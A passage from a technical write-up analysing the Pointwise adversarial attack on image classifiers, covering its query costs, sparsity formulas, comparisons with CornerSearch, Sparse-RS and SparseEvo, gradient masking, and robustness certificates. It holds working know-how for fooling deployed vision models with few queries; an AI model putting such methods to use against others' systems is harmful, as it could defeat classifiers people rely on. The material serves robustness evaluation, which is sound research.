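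A photograph of the target class usually differs from the original almost everywhere, so an attack that starts from it can change nearly every coordinate. But the attack can change each coordinate only to the photograph's value, which may be close to the original. If a coordinate is 0.45 in the cat picture and 0.50 in the dog photograph, keeping the change probably does little to make the classifier output "dog", and the attack can't try 1.0 instead. It may therefore need many weak changes where a few strong ones would have been enough.

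Fresh noise for each run gives the attack new pixels to choose from. Suppose that turning one particular black pixel white would fool the classifier, and that the noise turns 5% of the black pixels white. One noisy image has a 5% chance of including the right pixel, and ten have a 40% chance of including it at least once. If the attack needs a particular pair of pixels, the chances fall to 0.25% for one image and about 2.5% for ten. The real odds are probably better, because several different pixels or pairs may work, and noise that includes a pixel that strongly affects the classifier is more likely to flip the label and so serve as a starting image. In a targeted attack, each run can instead start from a different photograph of the target class.

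Schott and colleagues' results offer slight evidence that the starting image matters. On their digit network that first rounds each pixel to black or white, Pointwise left 39% of the digits correctly classified when it could change at most 12 pixels. Taking the better of Pointwise and plain salt-and-pepper noise for each digit lowered this to 38%. So for at least one digit, noise alone fooled the network with 12 or fewer changes, while Pointwise needed more. Pointwise never adds changes, so it would have done at least as well as the noise if it had started from that noisy image.

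### How often sparser images exist

Attacks with more access to the model can find sparser adversarial images that Pointwise missed. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* compares Pointwise with CornerSearch, the score-based attack from the previous section. CornerSearch ranks all the single-pixel changes, then combines changes drawn at random from the 100 best, favouring higher-ranked ones. It tries up to 1,000 pairs for each class, then sets of three, and so on up to 50 pixels, stopping when the label flips. Because it draws each combination afresh, a poor early choice doesn't limit later ones, as it can in Pointwise.

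The paper ran both attacks on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset:

| Images | Attack | Images fooled | Median pixels changed | Mean pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Pointwise, ten restarts | 92.35% | 8 | 8.82 |
| Handwritten digits | CornerSearch | 97.38% | 7 | 9.21 |
| Small colour photographs | Pointwise, ten restarts | 100% | 3 | 4.63 |
| Small colour photographs | CornerSearch | 99.56% | 2 | 2.75 |

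The medians differ by only one pixel, so Pointwise came close to CornerSearch on a typical image. Pointwise's lower mean on digits may be misleading, because the mean covers only successful attacks, and Pointwise failed on more digits than CornerSearch did. Those failures probably occurred because the noise never changed the predicted label, so Pointwise had no starting image.

The same paper also tested how many images each attack could get misclassified within a fixed pixel limit, using 500 images per dataset and different networks. On an ordinary digit classifier with a limit of 15 pixels, Pointwise left 25.6% of the images correctly classified, while a gradient-based attack left 3.6%. So for at least 22% of the digits, Pointwise missed an adversarial image with 15 or fewer changed pixels. On small photographs with a limit of 10 pixels, Pointwise left 15.2% correctly classified and CornerSearch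 left 2.2%, so Pointwise missed a sparse enough adversarial image for at least 13% of them.

These figures don't show whether Pointwise missed the sparser images because of the order of its resets, because reaching them required a joint reset, or because its starting image lacked the right pixels or values. To separate these causes, researchers could run Pointwise many times from the same starting image in different orders, then repeat this with new starting images. There seem to be no such published results.

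## How many queries the attack needs

Testing a reset takes one query. Each pass tests every change still in the image, so the number of queries in a run is the number of changes at the start of each pass, added up over all passes. In the first six-pixel example, the passes began with six, three and two changes, for a total of 11 queries.

Let D be the number of coordinates that differ from the original at the start, and k the number that still differ at the end. The formulas below exclude the queries used to find a starting image and for any binary search afterwards.

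### Adding up the passes

The simplest case is a run in which a reset that fails once would also fail at every later test. This is always so if adding changes to an adversarial image never stops it from being adversarial. The first pass then does all the useful work. It tests D changes, resets D − k of them and leaves k. The second pass tests those k changes again, every reset fails, and the attack stops. The total is

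D + k queries.

If the first pass resets nothing, there is no second pass and the run takes D queries. Otherwise k is between 1 and D − 1, so the run takes between D + 1 and 2D − 1 queries.

When most changes can be removed, the number of queries depends almost entirely on the starting image. With D = 3,072, a run that ends with 10 changes takes 3,082 queries, and one that ends with 100 takes 3,172.

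Visiting the coordinates in a better order wouldn't save many queries either. Any attack that resets at most one coordinate per query needs at least D − k queries to get from D changed coordinates to k. In the simple case, Pointwise uses only 2k more queries than this minimum.

A run takes longer if later passes succeed in resetting changes that earlier ones couldn't. The most expensive possibility is that every pass except the last resets exactly one change. The passes then begin with D, D − 1, D − 2 and so on down to 1, and the total is

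D + (D − 1) + … + 1 = D(D + 1)/2 queries.

This could happen if the changes formed a chain in which the attack could reset each change only after the one before it, and could never reset the last. If every pass happened to visit the chain in reverse order, each pass would reset only one change.

Random orders need fewer queries, because a pass sometimes reaches the next change in the chain after resetting the one before it. The next j changes come up in the right order with probability 1/j!, so a pass resets an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + …, or about 1.72, changes while the chain is long. This lowers the expected total from about 0.5 D² queries to about 0.29 D². A real network is unlikely to behave like one long chain, so most runs should need far fewer queries.

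### Restarting after each success

Because MindArmour starts a new scan after every successful reset, its cost depends on how long it waits for each success.

Suppose m changes remain and the attack could currently reset r of them. In a random order, these r changes divide the other m − r into r + 1 groups: one before the first resettable change, one after the last, and one between each neighbouring pair. By symmetry, each group contains (m − r)/(r + 1) changes on average. The attack tests everything in the first group without success and then makes its first reset, so the expected wait is

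1 + (m − r)/(r + 1) = (m + 1)/(r + 1) queries.

With 1,000 changes remaining, the wait grows as follows:

| Changes that the attack could reset | Expected queries until the next reset |
|---|---|
| 900 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.9 |
| 9 | 100.1 |
| 1 | 500.5 |

If no reset is possible, the scan tests all 1,000 changes and the reset stage ends.

Early in a run, when almost any reset works, restarting costs hardly anything. Later, the attack keeps retesting changes that it can't reset. Suppose k changes are indispensable from the start and the attack can always reset any of the others. Then r = m − k, and adding up the waits and the final failed scan gives an expected total of

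D + k(H − 1) queries, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(D − k + 1).

For D = 784 and k = 9, this is about 840 queries, compared with 793 for the version that continues down its list. The gap widens when more changes remain at the end. For D = 3,072 and k = 300, the totals are about 5,320 and 3,372.

Restarting sometimes takes fewer queries. In the chain example, only one reset is possible at any time, so r = 1 and the expected total is (D² + 3D)/4. This is slightly less than the 0.29 D² for the other version, which uses the rest of each pass to try changes that mostly can't be reset yet. Both versions have the same upper limit of D(D + 1)/2.

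The binary-search stage in Huawei's code adds 11 queries for each coordinate that it can't reset, one for the failed reset and ten for the search. Adjusting nine remaining coordinates therefore takes at least 99 queries, while the pass confirming that none of them can be reset takes nine.

### What this means for common image sizes

Researchers usually test these attacks on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet. The table shows how many queries are needed when every coordinate differs from the original at the start.

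| Images | Coordinates (D) | Most queries in the simple case (2D − 1) | Upper limit, D(D + 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 by 28, greyscale | 784 | 1,567 | 307,720 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32, colour | 3,072 | 6,143 | 4.7 million |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224, colour | 150,528 | 301,055 | 11.3 billion |

Doubling the width and height of an image multiplies the simple cost by four and the upper limit by about 16.

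These query counts may be practical for a researcher testing their own model. If the model takes 10 milliseconds per image, a first pass over 150,528 coordinates takes about 25 minutes. The tests for one image must run one after another, because each depends on whether the previous reset succeeded, but the researcher can attack many images in parallel.

Someone attacking an online service can make far fewer queries. Pointwise was not designed for this situation, and *Sparse-RS* (2020) groups it with attacks that aim for small changes rather than few queries. Other attacks in this group also need many queries. CornerSearch, the score-based attack from the previous section, needs eight queries per pixel for its first stage alone, or 401,408 for a 224 by 224 image. The Boundary Attack averaged 1.2 million queries per image in its authors' tests, about four times the most that Pointwise would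 need in the simple case.

### Why untargeted runs are usually cheap

In an untargeted attack, D is often much smaller than the number of coordinates in the image, because salt-and-pepper noise may flip the label after changing only a few pixels. Schott and colleagues measured how many pixels the noise alone had to change on several digit classifiers. Adding the number of pixels that remained after Pointwise gives a rough estimate of the cost of one run:

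| Digit classifier | Median pixels changed by noise alone | Median pixels changed after Pointwise | Estimated queries (D + k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44 | 9 | 53 |
| Network trained to resist L∞ attacks | 13.5 | 4 | 18 |
| Schott and colleagues' own classifier | 182.5 | 22 | 205 |

These estimates are rough because medians from two separate attacks don't add up exactly, and because the Pointwise figures are for the "10x" version. Even so, they suggest that ten runs would take only about 530 queries on the ordinary network and about 2,000 on Schott and colleagues' classifier. An attack that started with all 784 pixels changed would need at least 785 queries for a single run that resets any pixel.

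Finding the noisy image can take more queries than removing the noise. With the default settings in Foolbox, the search can use up to about 1,000 queries before Pointwise makes its first reset. MindArmour's version (Huawei, 2019) uses a binary search over the noise level, with ten steps by default. Anyone publishing a query count should therefore state whether it includes this search.

Results on colour photographs also suggest that untargeted runs finish quickly on small images. In tests by Vo and colleagues on CIFAR-10, Pointwise reached a median sparsity of 0.0078, or eight of 1,024 pixels, after 200 queries. The median was the same after 500 queries, so the attack had probably finished on a typical image by 200. Some images took longer, since the attack success rate rose from 88.0% at 200 queries to 96.2% at 500.

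On ImageNet, the same density of noise changes many more coordinates. Noise that alters 1% of them gives D ≈ 1,505, so a run in the simple case takes at most about 3,000 queries. At 4%, D is about 6,000, and the first pass alone exceeds a budget of 5,000 queries. Vo and colleagues' results are consistent with these estimates. The median fell from 0.0016 of the pixels (about 80) after 2,000 queries to 0.0012 (about 60) after 5,000, so some runs were still making progress after 2,000 queries.

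### Why targeted runs are not

When a targeted attack starts from a photograph of the target class, nearly every coordinate differs from the original image, so D is close to 3,072 on CIFAR-10 and 150,528 on ImageNet for any classifier.

Suppose the original image shows a cat and the starting image shows a dog. Resetting one of the 150,528 coordinates barely changes the picture, so the classifier nearly always still outputs "dog", as the attacker could have guessed without the query. If 99% of resets succeed, each label provides only about 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with a maximum of one bit when success and failure are equally likely.

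With a budget of 20,000 queries, the attack can test only 13% of the coordinates on ImageNet, and finishing its first pass would take 7.5 times as many queries. Even if it changed one coordinate per query and every reset succeeded, 130,528 coordinates would still differ from the original when the budget ran out.

Pasting in only a patch of the dog photograph would reduce the number of queries the run needs. If a patch of 56 by 56 pixels is enough, D is at most 9,408. In the simple case, the complete run then takes at most 18,815 queries, which fits within the same budget. However, the attacker has to find a suitable patch first.

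Pointwise also often runs out of queries when it attacks models that label every pixel. *SegPAR* reports that, with a budget of 1,000 queries, Pointwise used between 919 and 998 on average, depending on the model and dataset.

### Counting pixels instead of coordinates

For a colour image, an unfinished run looks even less successful when you count changed pixels, because the attack picks coordinates in random order and must pick all three from the same pixel before the count falls by one. Vo and colleagues give this as one reason Pointwise does badly on large images.

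They don't put a number on this effect, but a short calculation does. Suppose that all D coordinates differ at the start, that the attack visits them in random order, and that the first q resets all succeed. The chance that any particular coordinate is among those q is q/D. The chance that all three coordinates of a pixel are among them is very nearly (q/D)³. The expected share of pixels that still differ from the original is therefore about

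1 − (q/D)³.

After 20,000 successful resets on a 224 by 224 image, q/D is about 0.133 and its cube is about 0.0023. About 118 of the 50,176 pixels have all their original values back, while about 17,300 more are partly restored but still count as changed. For the same image, the sparsity is therefore 0.867 in coordinates and 0.9977 in pixels.

The number of changed pixels falls slowly at first and quickly towards the end of the pass. Restoring the first half of the pixels takes about 119,500 successful resets, or 79% of the coordinates, while restoring the rest takes only about 31,000 more.

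If the attack reset all three coordinates of a pixel with each query, it could restore up to 20,000 pixels within the same budget, for a sparsity of 0.60. The first pass would also need a third as many queries, 50,176 on ImageNet and 1,024 on CIFAR-10.

The gap between the number of changed coordinates and the number of changed pixels is largest in the middle of a targeted run. When a run ends, k changed coordinates belong to at least k/3 and at most k pixels. In an untargeted run, the gap also depends on the noise. If the noise changed only a pixel's red value, resetting that value restores the whole pixel.

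### Checking the calculation against published results

Vo and colleagues' paper introducing SparseEvo, an attack that resets many pixels at once, includes measurements that can be used to check the formula. They ran targeted Pointwise attacks with two query budgets on each of two datasets and measured sparsity in pixels. The calculated columns below are not from their paper, and assume that every coordinate differs at the start and that every query makes a successful reset.

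| Images | Queries | Coordinates still changed, calculated | Pixels still changed, calculated | Pixels still changed, reported median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 0.934 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 |
| ImageNet | 20,000 | 0.867 | 0.9977 | 0.9975 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.674 | 0.966 | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 0.349 | 0.724 | 0.786 |

On ImageNet, the calculation matches the first figure to four decimal places and differs from the second by 0.0002, or about ten pixels. It also fits a separate test by Vo and colleagues on 100 ImageNet pairs, in which the original Pointwise had a mean sparsity of 1.00 at every budget up to 20,000 queries, since 0.9977 rounds to 1.00.

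The formula fits the CIFAR-10 results less closely. After 1,000 queries, the attack had restored about 40 pixels instead of the predicted 35, probably because some coordinates already had the same value in both photographs. If about 1.3% of them did, the formula would give the reported figure.

After 2,000 queries, the attack had restored fewer pixels than predicted. By then, some resets were probably failing because the image had lost much of what made the classifier assign it to the target class. The reported sparsity corresponds to about 1,840 successful resets, so roughly 160 of the 2,000 would have failed, or about 200 after allowing for coordinates that matched from the start.

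The formula doesn't fit every published result. Zhou and colleagues report a median of about 0.66 on ImageNet after 20,000 queries. An attack that starts from an image differing from the original in every coordinate, and resets one coordinate per query, can get no lower than 0.867 in that many queries, so their runs must have differed from this description in some way.

The formula uses the image size and the number of queries, but no property of the classifier. It predicts Vo and colleagues' ImageNet results almost exactly, so those results mostly reflect an unfinished first pass. A much more robust network could have produced nearly the same 0.9975, as long as it also kept giving the target label during the first 20,000 resets. Vo and colleagues also attacked a vision transformer, whose internal design differs from that of the ResNet-50 in the table, and Pointwise again made little progress.

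The attack success rates in these tests are no more informative. Vo and colleagues report 0.0% for targeted Pointwise at all four budgets. Even if the attack had finished each pixel before starting the next and every reset had succeeded, 87% of the pixels would still have been changed on ImageNet after 20,000 queries, and 35% on CIFAR-10 after 2,000. Researchers usually count an attack as successful only if it changes at most a few per cent of pixels, so Pointwise was bound to fail at these budgets against any network.

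## What a Pointwise result says about a model

Researchers who test their own model can let every Pointwise run finish, so the number of pixels still changed at the end depends on the model and not on a query budget. A small number proves that the model is easy to fool, but a large number is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the attack may have missed an adversarial image with fewer changed pixels.

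### An upper bound on the smallest change

An attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest adversarial change. If Pointwise ends with 200 changed pixels, the smallest change could be anything from 1 to 200, so failing to find a smaller change doesn't prove that none exists.

The attack's distance for each image is at least as large as the true minimum, so its median distance over many images is at least as large as the true median. If a classifier keeps 80% accuracy against an attack that may change 12 pixels, its accuracy against the best possible 12-pixel changes is 80% or lower.

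Two upper bounds can't show which of two models is more robust. If Pointwise ends with 9 changes on one model and 22 on another, the fewest changes needed might still be 8 on the first and 3 on the second.

An attack's results also depend on how long it runs, and stopping it early can greatly overstate a model's robustness. In *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) tested their own digit classifier with Sparse-RS, a score-based attack that could change 8 pixels per image. The classifier's accuracy was 85.9% when the attack could use 300 queries, 73.2% with 1,000 and 58.8% with 5,000.

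Researchers have often made this kind of mistake. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around thirteen published defences, even though the designers had tried to test each one with attacks adapted to it.

### Gradient masking

A common cause of such overestimates is gradient masking, where small adversarial changes exist but the model's gradients give an attacker no useful direction for finding them.

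Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. Pixel values of 0.30 and 0.31 both become 0, so changing one to the other doesn't affect the scores, and the gradient is zero. The same is true of almost every other pixel. A gradient-based attack then has no direction to follow and may find nothing, even though turning three pixels from black to white might fool the classifier.

Gradient masking does not affect Pointwise because the attack uses only the model's predicted labels. Schott and colleagues used several decision-based attacks for this reason. On a network trained to resist L∞ changes, a gradient-based attack reached a median L2 distance of 4.8, while the Boundary Attack reached 1.4.

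This doesn't make Pointwise a strong attack on every model. Where gradients are informative, an attack that uses them may do better.

### The 2018 study of digit classifiers

Schott and colleagues' study asked whether any classifier was robust even on MNIST, which many researchers considered too easy. They compared six classifiers:

- an ordinary neural network;
- a similar network that first rounds every pixel to black or white;
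- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image;
- a network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ changes;
- their own classifier, ABS (short for "analysis by synthesis");
- Binary ABS, a version of ABS that rounds every pixel first.

ABS has a separate generative model for each of the ten digits, trained only on images of that digit. To classify an image, it searches for the closest match each model can generate and picks the digit under which the image is most likely.

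For L0 distance, the researchers reported the median number of changed pixels and the accuracy when an attack may change at most 12 pixels. They assigned a distance of zero to images the classifier already got wrong and an infinite distance to images on which the attack failed. The median is therefore the number of changed pixels at which accuracy falls to 50%.

The first version of the paper, from 2018, gives these results:

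| Classifier | Median pixels changed, noise alone | Median pixels changed, Pointwise | Accuracy at 12 pixels, Pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44 | 9 | 19% |
| Network with rounding | 44 | 11 | 39% |
| Nearest neighbour | 161 | 10 | 34% |
| L∞-trained network | 13.5 | 4 | 0% |
| ABS | 182.5 | 22 | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 158.5 | 36.5 | 82% |

The nearest-neighbour classifier shows why noise alone is a poor test. Noise had to change 161 pixels to fool it, about as many as for Binary ABS, which makes the classifier look very robust. But Pointwise had to change only 10, about as many as for the ordinary network.

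The final version, published at ICLR 2019, gives lower figures for both ABS models. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) quotes that version's medians as 16.5 pixels for ABS and 22 for Binary ABS. *Sparse-RS* quotes the final version's error rates at 12 pixels, which correspond to accuracies of 69% and 77%.

The medians for the other four classifiers stayed the same, so the researchers probably changed the ABS models and not the attack. The descriptions of ABS also suggest this. In the first version, ABS searches for a matching image in 20 optimisation steps, while *Sparse-RS* describes a search with 50.

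The two versions are easy to mix up because a median of 22 is the result for ABS in the first and for Binary ABS in the second. In 2022, Beliaev and colleagues still compared their test of ABS with the 78% from the first version.

### Training against L∞ changes

The L∞-trained network comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which reports an accuracy of more than 89% against the strongest attacks tested. In the standard test for this network, an attack may change every pixel, but none by more than 0.3. Pointwise may change a pixel by any amount, and it fooled the network by changing a median of four pixels. Even salt-and-pepper noise, which doesn't search for the right pixels, needed a median of only 13.5, less than 2% of the image. Both figures are upper bounds that a better attack could only lower, so they show that changing a few pixels can fool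 this network.

Schott and colleagues go further in the final abstract and say that the network is less robust in L0 distance than undefended networks. This claim is harder to establish because it compares two upper bounds, and a better attack might lower the undefended network's median from 9 to below 4.

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* reports later tests that help check the claim. They cover an ordinary network and the L∞-trained network, both from the 2017 paper, and two networks that the researchers trained to resist L2 and L0 changes. The table shows accuracy on 500 digits when an attack may change 15 pixels. Pointwise uses only labels, CornerSearch uses scores, and PGD₀ and SparseFool use gradients.

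| Training | Pointwise | CornerSearch | PGD₀ | SparseFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.6% | 9.2% | 3.6% | 41.2% |
| Against L∞ changes | 1.6% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 96.0% |
| Against L2 changes | 73.0% | 55.4% | 34.0% | 85.0% |
| Against L0 changes | 55.8% | 39.8% | 74.6% | 63.6% |

Pointwise and CornerSearch show that almost every digit still has an adversarial image with 15 or fewer changed pixels after L∞ training. The gradient-based attacks failed to find many of these images, so they made the training look more effective than it was. Accuracy rose from 41.2% to 96.0% under SparseFool and from 3.6% to 60.0% under PGD₀.

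Gradient masking is the most likely reason, though the paper doesn't suggest it. Schott and colleagues argue that much of the L∞-trained network's robustness could come from effectively rounding pixel values. Their network with explicit rounding had the same median L∞ distance, 0.34. Rounding removes small changes and hides the gradient, but it doesn't protect against changing a pixel from black to white.

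Across the four attacks, the lowest accuracy was 3.6% for the ordinary network and 0.0% for the L∞-trained one. This agrees with Schott and colleagues' ranking, but the gap is small because 15 changes can fool both networks on nearly every digit.

The ranking doesn't hold for small colour photographs. With a limit of 10 pixels, L∞ training raised accuracy from 15.2% to 28.6% under Pointwise and from 2.2% to 10.8% under CornerSearch, so it seems to have helped a little. One possible reason is that rounding works well only on images whose pixels are nearly all black or white.

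*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) compares digit networks trained against different kinds of change, using the first 1,000 test images and ten Pointwise restarts. It limits the L1 or L2 distance of the changes, not the number of pixels:

| Training | Gradient-based L∞ attack | Pointwise, L2 limit | Pointwise, L1 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against L∞ changes | 90.3% | 40.6% | 5.3% |
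| Against L2 changes | 0.4% | 95.1% | 83.3% |
| Against L1 changes | 0.0% | 96.7% | 89.1% |

Each network remains highly accurate against the kind of change it was trained on, but the L∞-trained network does badly against Pointwise, and the other two fail against the L∞ attack. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which distance metric the attack used.

### Pointwise in L2 distance

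Pointwise found much larger L2 perturbations than the Boundary Attack on the ordinary network, but smaller ones on the network with rounding. Its perturbations were also smaller on Binary ABS, with a median of 3.1 compared with 6.0, probably because this model rounds its pixels too.

Neither attack came close to the best result for Binary ABS. An attack that estimated gradients from the model's scores reached a median of 1.6, and taking the best result for each image across all the L2 attacks gave 1.3. Pointwise's 3.1 was more than twice that, and gradient masking can't have caused the gap.

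### Testing the ABS result again

Schott and colleagues had many attacks for L2 distance, including one designed for ABS, but only Pointwise and salt-and-pepper noise for L0 distance. The noise added almost nothing. In the first version of the paper, taking the better of the two attacks for each image, instead of Pointwise alone, lowered the median L0 distance for Binary ABS from 36.5 to 36 and left the median for ABS unchanged. Their conclusion that the ABS models were the most robust in L0 distance therefore rested almost entirely on Pointwise.

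Sparse-RS later attacked both models again. It starts by setting 12 random pixels to black or white. It then repeatedly swaps some of them for other pixels and keeps a swap if it lowers the margin, the correct class's lead over the next best. Unlike Pointwise, it can change pixels that were unchanged at the start, but it needs the model's scores.

They also ran CornerSearch with a budget of 50,000 queries, and ran Sparse-RS five times with 10,000 queries per run. The table shows accuracy at 12 changed pixels. The Pointwise figures come from the final version of Schott and colleagues' paper, and the others come from tests on 100 images.

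| Attack | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, ten runs | 69% | 77% |
| CornerSearch | 71% | 72% |
| Sparse-RS | 45% | 49% |

Sparse-RS fooled each model on more than half of the images, so the true median for each model on the full set of images is at most 12 pixels. Pointwise had given medians of 16.5 and 22 pixels.

With 100 images, each percentage is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The 49% for Binary ABS therefore doesn't show that the median for the whole test set is below 12. But accuracy fell by 24 points for one model and 28 for the other, and chance is unlikely to account for drops that large. Pointwise made both models look considerably more robust than they are.

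CornerSearch did no better than Pointwise on ABS, even though it uses the model's scores. Scores help only if the attack uses them well, and the way Sparse-RS replaces pixels may matter as much as its access to scores.

ABS may still be more robust than the ordinary network, whose accuracy under Pointwise was only 19% at 12 pixels. The two Sparse-RS figures don't show whether it is, because they too are upper bounds. A fair comparison would also run Sparse-RS on the ordinary network, where it would probably reduce accuracy to below 19%.

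### Which pixel values the attack may use

The number of pixels an attack needs also depends on the values it may give them. Pointwise normally keeps these values between black and white. Beliaev and colleagues let attacks use values up to 100 times the normal limit. The accuracy of ABS under Sparse-RS then fell to 0%, and the median number of pixels Pointwise changed fell to one.

An ordinary image file can't contain a pixel brighter than white, so this doesn't contradict the earlier results for ABS. It matters for a classifier whose inputs have no natural limits, because the number of changed inputs then means little without the range of allowed values.

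Beliaev and colleagues designed a network to withstand such extreme values. In an ordinary network, each unit in the first layer multiplies the pixels by a set of weights and adds up the products. Theirs first discards the ten largest and ten smallest products, so a few extreme pixels can't dominate the sum. They also trained the network on adversarial images. They then ran Pointwise ten times per image on this network and on an ordinary one:

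| Digit network | Median pixels changed, normal range | Median pixels changed, 100 times the range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13 | 1 |
| With extreme products discarded | 21 | 17 |

### When Pointwise ranks models in the wrong order

Pointwise overestimates robustness more for some models than for others, so it can rank models incorrectly.

In the tests with 15 changed pixels, the L2-trained digit network had a higher accuracy under Pointwise than the L0-trained one (73.0% against 55.8%), but a smaller lowest accuracy under any of the four attacks (34.0% against 39.8%). The two measures therefore rank the networks' robustness in opposite orders.

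Results on small photographs include a more extreme case. The same researchers trained one network against sparse changes that are also hard to see. With a limit of 10 pixels, they compared it with four others:

| Training | Accuracy under Pointwise | Accuracy under CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.2% | 2.2% |
| Against L∞ changes | 28.6% | 10.8% |
| Against L2 changes | 37.6% | 13.8% |
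| Against L0 changes | 64.2% | 46.0% |
| Against sparse, faint changes | 41.6% | 5.6% |

The last network ranks second out of five under Pointwise but fourth under CornerSearch. Anyone choosing between defences by Pointwise alone could therefore pick one that offers little protection. The other four networks come in the same order under both attacks, so Pointwise's rankings have some value, but they need checking with a different kind of attack.

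### Comparing an attack with a certificate

A certificate is a proof that no change up to a certain size can fool a classifier on a given image. It gives a lower bound on the smallest adversarial change, while an attack gives an upper bound, so the true value lies between them. Levine and Feizi measured both bounds for the same MNIST classifier.

The classifier makes many copies of an image, each showing only 45 of its 784 pixels, chosen at random. A neural network labels every copy, and the most common label wins. An attacker who changes a few pixels can affect only the copies that show at least one of them.

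If the attacker changes ρ pixels, the chance that a copy includes at least one of them is

Δ = 1 − C(784 − ρ, 45) / C(784, 45),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For ρ = 8, Δ is about 0.38. In the worst case, the attacker turns all of these copies against the correct label. If more than 88% of the copies originally had the correct label, more than half still have it after the attack, and the classifier's answer stays the same.

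The classifier can't check every possible copy, so it estimates the vote from 10,000 random ones, and each certificate holds with at least 95% confidence. On at least half of the test images, the classifier is certifiably robust to any change of up to 8 pixels. Pointwise, with ten restarts per image, had to change a median of 31 pixels to fool it. The median size of the smallest change that fools this classifier should therefore lie between 8 and 31 pixels.

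The two medians come from slightly different tests. The certified one covers the whole MNIST test set, but the researchers ran Pointwise on only 275 images because each query required classifying 10,000 copies. They also counted the attack as successful when the vote was too close for the classifier to give an answer, which makes Pointwise's median lower than it would be if only wrong labels counted.

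Part of the gap between 8 and 31 comes from the certificate. Δ passes 0.5 at 12 changed pixels, so this method can't certify more than 11 even if every copy of the original image gets the correct label. The classifier may well be robust to more changes than that. Pointwise may also have missed adversarial images with fewer changed pixels, as it did on ABS. Levine and Feizi chose the attack partly because their classifier has no usable gradients, and they had no results from a second L0 attack to compare it with.

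A certificate can also settle comparisons that attacks alone can't. The median smallest change is at most 4 pixels for the L∞-trained network and at least 8 for Levine and Feizi's classifier. Apart from the small statistical uncertainty, their classifier is therefore more robust by this measure, and no future attack can reverse the order. The same argument doesn't work for Schott and colleagues' ordinary network, because Pointwise's upper bound for it is 9, just above the certified 8.

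## Resetting many pixels at once in grouped Pointwise and SparseEvo

Pointwise runs out of queries in targeted attacks because each query resets at most one coordinate. An attack can use fewer queries by resetting a group of changed coordinates and checking the label once. If the image is still adversarial, the whole group stays reset. If not, the attack has to undo all of the resets, including those that would have worked on their own.

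### Choosing the size of a group

Software testers have a similar problem when they shorten a program that triggers a crash. They delete some lines, check whether the crash still happens, and put the lines back if it doesn't. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging*, analyse a method that chooses how many elements to delete at once. Suppose each element has the same probability p of being indispensable, independently of the others. A group of s elements then contains no indispensable one with probability (1 − p)ˢ, so the expected number of elements removed by one test is

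s(1 − p)ˢ.

The table applies this formula to an image attack:

| Share of changes that are indispensable | Changes removed per query, single resets | Groups of 8 | Groups of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 7.9 | 112.6 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 7.4 | 35.4 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.03 | practically 0 |

The best group size is −1/ln(1 − p), or roughly 1/p when p is small, and about 37% of tests succeed at that size. An attack whose tests succeed much more often could use larger groups, and one whose tests succeed much less often should use smaller ones.

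The best number of pixels to reset at once falls during a run. If 40 pixels are indispensable and 50,176 are still changed, the attack should reset about 1,250 at a time. Once only 400 are still changed, it should reset nine or ten. Zhou and colleagues describe the same pattern in image attacks, where large groups work well early but later make the image lose its adversarial label more often.

Real networks don't fit the formula exactly. The attack may be able to reset any one of a hundred changes but not all of them together, because each contributes a little to the wrong label. Conversely, in the earlier example with an edge between two pixels, resetting either pixel alone failed, but resetting both at once would have worked.

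### Grouped Pointwise on ImageNet

Vo and colleagues modified Pointwise to reset several randomly chosen coordinates per query and kept the group size fixed throughout each run. They tested six sizes in targeted attacks on 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs, along with the original attack and their own attack, SparseEvo. The table shows the mean share of pixels still changed:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
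|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, single resets | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Groups of 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Groups of 8 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Groups of 16 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Groups of 32 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Groups of 64 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Groups of 128 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
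| SparseEvo | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The best group size for Pointwise shrinks as the query budget grows: 128 at 1,000 queries, 64 at 4,000, 32 at 8,000, 16 at 12,000 and 8 at 20,000. Groups of 4 might do better than groups of 8 with a larger budget, since trying every coordinate once in groups of 4 takes 37,632 queries.

### How often the attack rejects a group

The cubic formula from the section on queries also works for groups. If the attack resets n coordinates per query and every reset succeeds, the share of pixels still changed after q queries is about

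1 − (nq/D)³,

as long as nq is no larger than D, the number of coordinates that differ at the start. On ImageNet, D is about 150,528.

As long as few groups fail, the formula closely matches the measured results. For groups of 4, it predicts 0.990 after 8,000 queries and 0.968 after 12,000, and the measured values are 0.99 and 0.97. With more queries, the measured values are higher than predicted, and we can estimate how many groups the attack rejected from the gap.

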